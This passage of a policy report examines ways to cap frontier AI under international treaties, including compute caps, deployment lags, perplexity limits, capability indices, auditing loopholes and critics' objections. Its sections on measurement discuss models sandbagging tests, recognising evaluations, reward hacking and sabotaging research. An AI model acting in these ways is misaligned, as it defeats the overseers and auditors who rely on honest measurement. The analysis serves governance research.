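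Safety research is probably the hardest case. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful, and the company would have a strong incentive to call it safety research. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield allow for possible exemptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", but would consider dropping one or both if the definition proved too hard to apply.

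Another approach is to set minimum shares of compute for the uses a government wants to encourage. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that a company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge whether the safety research was really about safety, because the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. Any capabilities research it counted as safety research would therefore benefit its competitors as much as itself.

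Researchers who must publish everything may avoid using the company's best code and methods, which would make their work less relevant to its real models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions to publication, and raise the minimum only if the arrangement produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress. They would also adjust the minimums according to a capability index.

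Even then, they expect some leakage. When they modelled the full 70% and 25% minimums, they assumed that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of the company's compute would. The real capabilities research effort would then be twice the amount recorded in the accounts.

### Loopholes and the 6% error

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish that the recorded compute is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat their scheme. Five target the logging of workloads, and two affect the conversion of the log into published shares. They worry most about the last two, using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities work, because both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. Staff who need to meet a target may start describing doubtful projects in the most convenient way. Dean and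 Larsen would require each company to state explicitly that it was doing neither.

Executives could also deceive the auditor, or a group of employees could hide work from the executives. Dean and Larsen expect the reporting duty to help, since a chief executive and board who are responsible for the figures will want to be sure they are true.

They think the basic scheme is not robust enough to verify an actual slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is a projection for a system that has not been built. If the 6% figure means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15%, the most the cap allowed, might be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. The idle share in their example is about as large, at 7%, so an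 auditor would also need good evidence that those machines were idle.

Rival governments would find this harder than one government regulating its own companies. Lifland and colleagues expect that the United States and China would struggle to agree on auditors, and that each might demand more access than a domestic regulator would need. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its chips temporarily, because a shutdown would be easier to verify. The Institute for Progress recommends that a consortium of government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, which would at least show what such checks involve.

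However, an accurate audit would not make a cut last. If an agreement collapsed, the chips that serve customers could soon go back to research, which is a form of compute overhang.

### Making researchers use older models

The main alternative to a cap is a deployment lag. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, define it as a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it is at least a certain number of months old, or no more capable than models that are. A company could sell a new model to the public immediately, but its own researchers would have to keep using an older one. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a nine-month lag. A related rule, called a freeze, would bar the use of any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

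Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports a shorter lag. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development but calls for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days voluntarily. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that development should stop altogether and that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate.

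Lags have some advantages over caps. Lifland and colleagues point out that most of the extra time from a constant cap comes while AI is still relatively weak. They would prefer to slow progress later, when the risks are greater and AI could help more with safety. In their model, a lag allows faster progress than the minimum shares do at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. It also postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own ends. A lag has little downside if AI turns out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it.

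Short lags would delay AI progress only slightly, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland generously assumes that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. AI that matches the best human AI researchers would then arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Dean and Larsen expect a much longer delay, of a year, from a 15% cap, but such a cap is far more drastic than a wait of two or three months, and both estimates come from a group that favours caps.

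Lifland and Dean rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of a lag are more structural and longer-term. If one proved much easier to introduce, they would push for that one. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block companies from using new models internally, mainly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

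Even with a lag, governments would have to check how companies use their compute. Lifland explains that an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running a restricted model and that no chips were missing from the records. The auditor would also have to check that the company was not getting research help from the public version of its own new model, or from a competitor's. The auditor would therefore still have to decide what counts as AI research, but would no longer have to work out what share of the company's compute it uses.

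## The case for measuring capability itself

Some of the proposed rules on compute use, such as the freeze and the deployment lag, already require a way to measure capability. A treaty could go further and limit measured capability itself, regardless of how the developer achieved it.

A limit on capability itself would keep its meaning as algorithms improve, unlike a limit on chips or operations. It would cover any mixture of chips, data and algorithms, and inspectors would not have to decide whether a particular job counted as research.

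Capability is hard to express as a number. Two candidates are a model's error in predicting text and its score on tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based mainly on prediction error. Anthropic's chief scientist replied in December that this measure was not enough.

### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is a model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

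log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability given to the first one. A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better.

If a short text has two tokens, and a model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25, the errors are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.04. If another company's software splits the same text into four tokens, a model that predicts the text exactly as well might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which also multiply to one eighth. The total error is still 2.08, but dividing it by four tokens instead of two halves the log-perplexity to 0.52.

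Companies split text into tokens differently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. According to Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that an adjustment was not hard and that nobody had yet made a specific proposal.

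Even a fair average can mislead, because *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, one model gives the right answer to each of two yes-or-no questions a probability of 60%, so it gets both right. Another gives the right answer 99% on the first question and 45% on the second, so it gets the second wrong. The second model still has the lower log-perplexity, 0.40 against 0.51, because it was so confident on the first question.

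### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that AI models gain most of their abilities by learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of those abilities. Predicting the next line of a program well, for example, may require working out what the program does. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore proposes log-perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

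Developers would commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Further limits would follow, slowing capability growth in stages without requiring any developer to give up an existing model.

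Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. At 0.69, a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% on average (using the geometric mean), compared with about 40% for GPT-4o, whose log-perplexity was about 0.904. Pachocki also expects that by then current methods of checking models' behaviour will work less well and models will be more aware of being tested.

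*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to the article. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. One commentator thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. A government that agreed to a limit of 0.7 would therefore not know which capabilities it was forbidding.

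### What happened in February 2026

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on one fixed sample of its own code. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A developer would need about 11 months to lower log-perplexity from 0.70 to 0.68 at the older rate, and less than seven weeks at the newer one.

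The break could mean that AI research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does more of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once around March 2026. OpenAI would then have used spare compute for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to know this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If gw is right, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up and would be a poor guide to future progress.

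The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample is small. He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. The newer method has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer tokens, which raises the error per token. Without a correction, progress before 2026 would look slower than it was, and the later break would look sharper.

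The choice of text matters too. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from dull work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. A developer that included more code would probably do better on OpenAI's sample, even if its model improved less at other things.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of this difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different text, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

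### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Unlike tests of the finished model, such a forecast would give a developer some warning before the model crossed a limit. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

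Loss does not measure the abilities that a model gains through reinforcement learning. A developer can also change the loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the riskier way to gain capability because rewarding a model for results can teach it to exploit flaws in the grading instead of doing the task.

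Kaplan's examples compare loss with scores on Anthropic's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the figures. The last column below adds scores from an independent source, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with error ranges where Epoch AI gives them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 | 130.0 |
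| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version ("3.6") | nearly equal for all three | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version for Epoch AI | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

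Epoch AI's scores support Kaplan on the main points. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 18 to 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores about ten points lower, and their error ranges do not overlap. The gap between the first two Claude models is too small to be sure of, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is clearly ahead of the first. A limit on loss set in 2024 at GPT-4o's level would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1.

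Loss is still relevant despite these figures. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, more than a year's progress at the old rate, and it scored about ten points higher without the heavy reinforcement learning used for o3. Better pretraining and reinforcement learning can both raise scores, but a limit on loss covers only pretraining.

The two measures put the acceleration in different years. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. It notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up came from OpenAI alone and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale reinforcement learning caused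 both, with Anthropic adopting it later.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but METR found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or its own. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to work on a problem for longer. Improving at this can raise a model's scores while its loss hardly changes. The researchers presented this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

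In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of the limit, in which nobody would train a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it plausible that further training could already turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They would still welcome the limit as a first standard that others could extend. However, they rate it below other pacing proposals and would like it much better if it also kept unused algorithms from building up.

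### What one point on an index means

A capability index includes the gains from reinforcement learning, since it scores the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical method called item response theory, which test designers also use to compare people who sat different exams. Each model has an unknown capability C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply scores on it rise as capability rises. The expected score is

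score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The score rises to 73% for a model one unit above that difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. This matters because old models are rarely tested on new benchmarks.

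The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values set the scale for the other models. It could equally have chosen 1 and 2 without changing the ranking, so the numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step from 130 to 140 also may not be as large as the step from 140 to 150, because the size of each step depends on the assumed curve, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well.

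Warheads can be added and subtracted, so a country with 1,000 that destroys 100 has 900 left. The scores of two models that each score 130 cannot be meaningfully added, and a second copy of a model has the same score as the first. The natural figure for a country would be the score of its best model. Deleting that model would lower the figure only to the score of the second best, and deleting all the others instead would leave it unchanged. An index can therefore support a ceiling, which needs only a ranking, but a timetable of equal cuts would need every point on the index to represent the same amount of capability.

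A ceiling has problems of its own. In an Epoch AI table whose newest models date from December 2025, GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, with a range of 149.0 to 157.0. That range is about as wide as the gap between o1 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Epoch AI's later page *GPT-5.2* gives the model 155. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, so GPT-5.2 would have gone from meeting a ceiling of 153 to exceeding it without any change to the model. A treaty could freeze the formula and the list of tests, but then the tests would go out of date.

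The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the formula. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for its own index and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks, while progress in mathematics drives the top end of Epoch AI's index. Each government would presumably favour the tests on which its own models did worse.

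A score also depends on how much inference the test allows. Epoch AI's table gives o3's score at its "high" setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with up to 64,000 tokens for thinking. The same weights would probably score lower with less inference, so a treaty would have to set the amount.

Time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, looks more like a physical unit. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much errors in those human times would matter. The doubling rate of horizons changed by less than 10%, so the trend is solid. But if the human times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another, a horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a model measured at 100 hours might really be at 43 or 230. Accounting for people who tried the tasks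 and failed would also raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Why measurement is getting harder

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. One general reason is that a benchmark can no longer rank models once several of them score near the top. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating.

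Harder tests cost more because they require finding tasks that take skilled people days or weeks, then paying people to attempt them. METR had to estimate how long some of its tasks would take because no human had completed them.

High scores can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes*, a list of its short research updates, includes a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the coding agents' work that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. A treaty would have to settle whether it limits test scores or useful work, which takes longer to judge.

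### Hidden ability

A ceiling on capability would make companies want low test scores instead of the high ones they normally want. Researchers use the term "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to fail certain tests, or a model might do so without any instruction.

The same trick works on loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would give it infinite perplexity on ordinary text. A smaller distortion would be harder to spot. If a model always gave one particular token a probability of one in a billion, and that token made up one in every thousand tokens of the test text, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.02. That is the whole difference between 0.68 and 0.70, yet the model could otherwise be as capable as before. Davidmanheim agrees that this kind of sabotage is easy, but thinks the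 loss of a pretrained model is still harder to game than most other measures.

Some changes would be suspicious but not clearly dishonest. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or change how it splits text, for its own reasons. Larsen and colleagues say it could be quite unclear whether this counts as gaming.

Larsen and colleagues propose having technical auditors read the training code and data. The auditors could also briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden, which researchers call elicitation. A trusted third party could hold a common test set for all companies. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst cases, after which the standard could be improved.

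Elicitation can prove that a model breaches a capability ceiling but not that it complies, because a model that fails a task may lack the ability or may be hiding it. The problem is worse if models recognise tests. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in a METR note of 16 November 2026, had AI agents examine 19 tests of models' behaviour and 36 tests of their ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell behaviour tests from ability tests, often because the setting looked fake. A model would need some such skill to fail only the tests that matter, though the finding does not show that models fail tests deliberately.

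Kaplan would use several measures instead of one, which should make cheating harder. Besides overall capability, Anthropic plans to track how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

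Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early trial of outside access, and let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable for a company, and it would be greater between governments. An inspector who had to rule out hidden ability would need to see the training methods, which could help the inspector's own country build a more capable model.

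## The case that AI offers nothing suitable to count

Chips, training runs, shares of compute and test scores each fail at least one of the five tests of a good unit. Supporters of limits tend to treat these failures as separate problems that a well-written treaty could allow for. Some critics think they all fail for the same reason, that AI is not the kind of thing arms control can count.

### A category error

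Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make this charge most directly. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. In late July 2025 the United States and China each published a plan for AI. Dodge and Hochberg accuse both plans of a "category error", that of treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In their view AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the industry behind it: computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument.)

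Dodge and Hochberg give the example of a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps to design a protein in the evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory". An inspector who counted the chips or the model files would get the same number all day. They conclude that neither inspections nor ceilings can work for chip time, weights, engineers or electricity.

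The charge does not fit the two plans very well. Dodge and Hochberg describe the American plan as being about winning a race and the Chinese plan as being about international cooperation, and they mention no numerical cap in either. The charge better fits the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which uses both counts and caps.

The example shows that an inventory cannot reveal what people use a model for. Nuclear inventories had the same limitation, since a count of silos did not show where the missiles were aimed. The treaties limited what each side was able to do, using launchers as a proxy for destructive power. A cap on training compute would likewise use operations as a proxy for capability, and inspectors would not need to know whether the next model would write briefs or phishing emails. The example is stronger evidence of what a country would lose under a cap, because training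 compute, unlike a missile, also has peaceful uses such as the briefs and the proteins.

### Why Dodge and Hochberg would refuse a treaty anyway

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI arms control would be a mistake, an argument that would hold even if someone found a perfect unit. They believe China wants such a treaty for two reasons. The first is that Beijing intends to cheat, knowing that American law would bind American companies while the Chinese Communist Party ignored the rules at home. The second is that China is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.

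Their main precedents are the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about but lacked the will to punish. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

The German case is a fair warning that detection achieves little without enforcement. But Dodge and Hochberg's argument applies to arms control with any determined rival, whatever the technology, so it gives no reason to think that AI is harder to count than missiles. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who thought meaningful limits between such adversaries politically impossible. If he was right, SALT and START were mistakes too. Dodge and Hochberg base their claim about Beijing's intentions largely on China's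 conduct under trade agreements.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues more carefully that if the leading country expects its lead to become lasting and decisive, it has no reason to accept monitoring, and no verification technology can create a shared interest in restraint. If neither country expects a small lead to last, both could benefit from early warning of each other's large training runs, even without a cap. This bargain would be weaker than a reduction, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that even partially successful agreements can improve stability.

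### The tank, the fermenter and the data centre

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe present a general theory of which technologies governments can control. They start from the fact that almost all military technology has civilian counterparts. Technologies differ in how easily outsiders can tell the military and civilian versions apart (distinguishability) and in how widely armed forces and the economy use them (integration).

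Distinguishability depends on physical features, on how and where a country builds and deploys the technology, and on how quickly it can convert civilian versions to military use. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more, and if integration is also high, they learn more about other weapons and commercial products in the process. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would then give away too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the theory on 24 technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases, six of which are in the table.

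| Technology | Military and civilian versions | Integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets, 1970–2020 | Easy to tell apart | Low | Agreements with various kinds of verification |
| Armoured vehicles, 1914–2020 | Easy to tell apart | High in armed forces, low in the economy | Agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Nuclear technology, 1945–2020 | Hard to tell apart | Low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
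| Biotechnology, 1953–2020 | Hard to tell apart | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Agreement without verification |
| Space technology, 1970–2020 | Hard to tell apart | High | Talks but no agreement |
| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | Hard to tell apart | High | No agreement |

A tank is hard to mistake for a civilian vehicle, so the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe could set numerical limits on armoured vehicles and let inspectors check that they were met. The treaty restricted when and where inspectors could go, because armies keep tanks close to other things they want to hide.

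A fermenter is much harder to verify because, as Daley notes, it can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, although Daley also blames ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as hard a case as the fermenter. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software, and both armies and companies to use AI for almost everything. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors can visit a nuclear power station and learn little about the country's conventional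 forces, but inspectors of an AI company would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and its plans for using the model.

People disagree about why nuclear inspections succeeded. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) credits a sharp line between civil and military programmes, since a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe think the line was blurred, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and that governments accepted inspectors because nuclear technology had so few other uses. If the Bulletin article is right, AI lacks the dividing line that made inspections work, and no treaty can supply one. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the obstacle is what else inspectors would learn, and better inspection tools might reduce that.

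The theory also assumes a treaty that forbids military uses and allows civilian ones. A cap on every training run above a certain size would cover both, so inspectors would have much less need to tell them apart. Inspectors could still learn too much, because one data centre may hold both commercial products and intelligence work. Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI is a reasonable extrapolation, but their evidence does not quite cover AI. They left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because including them would have biased the results in their favour.

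Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and military missiles, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Launchers became a usable unit partly because of engineering decisions that had little to do with arms control.

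Daley places data centres somewhere between missile silos and fermenters in ease of monitoring. A large cluster is easy to spot, but a monitor who checked how operators used it might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its compute and where the bottlenecks were. Daley fears a spiral in which worries about spying reduce monitors' access, reduced access leaves more doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

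Even so, Daley thinks monitoring training compute is defensible for now, because a large training run is a visible industrial event that leaves evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect this to work permanently, partly because a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, it finds that governments could probably verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which could include installing purpose-built verification hardware. Dodge and Hochberg call visibility "impossible" for AI but do not examine any such scheme in detail.

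### Counting compute because it is countable

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, call the belief that danger grows with compute a mirage and explain how compute became the target of regulation. Researchers found that large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, improved predictably with scale, so the compute budget became a convenient one-number summary of how advanced a model was. Chips were also physical objects that officials already knew how to license and inspect. The American executive order of October 2023 cited the dangers of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a threshold number of computing operations triggered its reporting rules.

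Proponents of this view point to Ukraine, whose forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. The models run on small Nvidia computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Someone in China created Zhousidun, a dataset for training models to identify radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Cheap weapons guided by such models can destroy ships or vehicles that cost far more. Chinese companies have also trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that American export rules allowed them to buy.

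Gupta and Reddie add that a threshold without a clearly defined purpose is easy to bargain away. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department said it would withdraw a four-month-old framework for controlling exports of chips and model weights, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. That December the administration agreed to let selected Chinese customers buy H200 chips, with the government taking a share of the revenue.

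The Ukrainian example shows that a compute limit would be a bad way to control military AI in general. It has little bearing on a treaty on frontier AI, which would not need to stop small drones, just as SALT did not need to limit rifles. The DeepSeek example partly reflects loopholes in the export rules. A treaty that counted in H100-equivalents would have included the chips those rules let through. The example is a stronger objection as evidence that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware, which would weaken any fixed limit on compute.

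### Smuggled chips and home-made ones

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) claims that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites reports of widespread smuggling through third countries and the efficiency gains of companies such as DeepSeek. The paper is about American export controls, which China never agreed to and has strong reasons to evade. A treaty partner might also cheat, but it would have agreed to be checked. Chatham House accepts that the controls still appear to have left Chinese companies with less compute, so a limit that is partly evaded may slow the race without stopping it.

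Its solution is to combine compute thresholds, restrictions on who can run which queries and at what scale, and identity checks on cloud customers. Evading all three would be much harder than evading one. This is an argument against relying on a single unit, and START I did not rely on one either.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. The commentary adds that a single old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

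Both points are good objections to copying non-proliferation, which tries to keep most countries from getting their first bomb. They are weaker objections to copying SALT and START. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so no single weapon was decisive, and each built its own missiles, so neither could cut off the other's supply. A Chinese-American limit on compute could work even if China made all its own chips, as long as inspectors could count them.

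### What the critics would do instead

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and skilled people, while developing AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that such leverage lasts five to ten years. They argue that rules on how people use models would not help much, because users can fairly easily get around the safeguards of any leading model. But their own evidence shows that export controls have gaps too. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. American officials would have to track chips worldwide without the inspectors a treaty might provide.

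Gupta and Reddie would test for specific dangerous abilities, such as designing a workable way to make a new toxic chemical or writing code that exploits a software flaw. A government body would run the tests in a secure facility, on different kinds of hardware. If mid-range chips were enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to tighten its thresholds. Officials would still count compute, but with better evidence about where to set the limit. They would also have to deal with models that hide their abilities.

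The AI Frontiers commentary recommends standards bodies modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, along with each industry's existing regulators. These would govern how people use AI without restricting the growth of frontier models. In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest agreements that limit behaviour instead of possession, but admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

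A 2025 chapter proposes an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would make military AI recognisable through digital watermarks, special hardware or separate networks, and would refuse to supply military AI to countries that did not follow these standards. Companies might join to keep government customers. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

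A watermark can identify a military system that its owner has declared, but it cannot prove that an unmarked copy of the same model is civilian. The cartel would also not limit how capable AI becomes. Vaynman and Volpe expect it to work only if the first country to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, gains no overwhelming advantage over its rivals. Many people who want to reduce frontier AI fear that the first country would gain such an advantage.

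## How fast better algorithms erode a limit on compute

Most of the critics' objections concern whether rival governments could agree on a limit and enforce it. Even with perfect inspections, though, a limit on training compute would weaken over time, because algorithmic progress keeps raising the capability that a given number of FLOP can produce.

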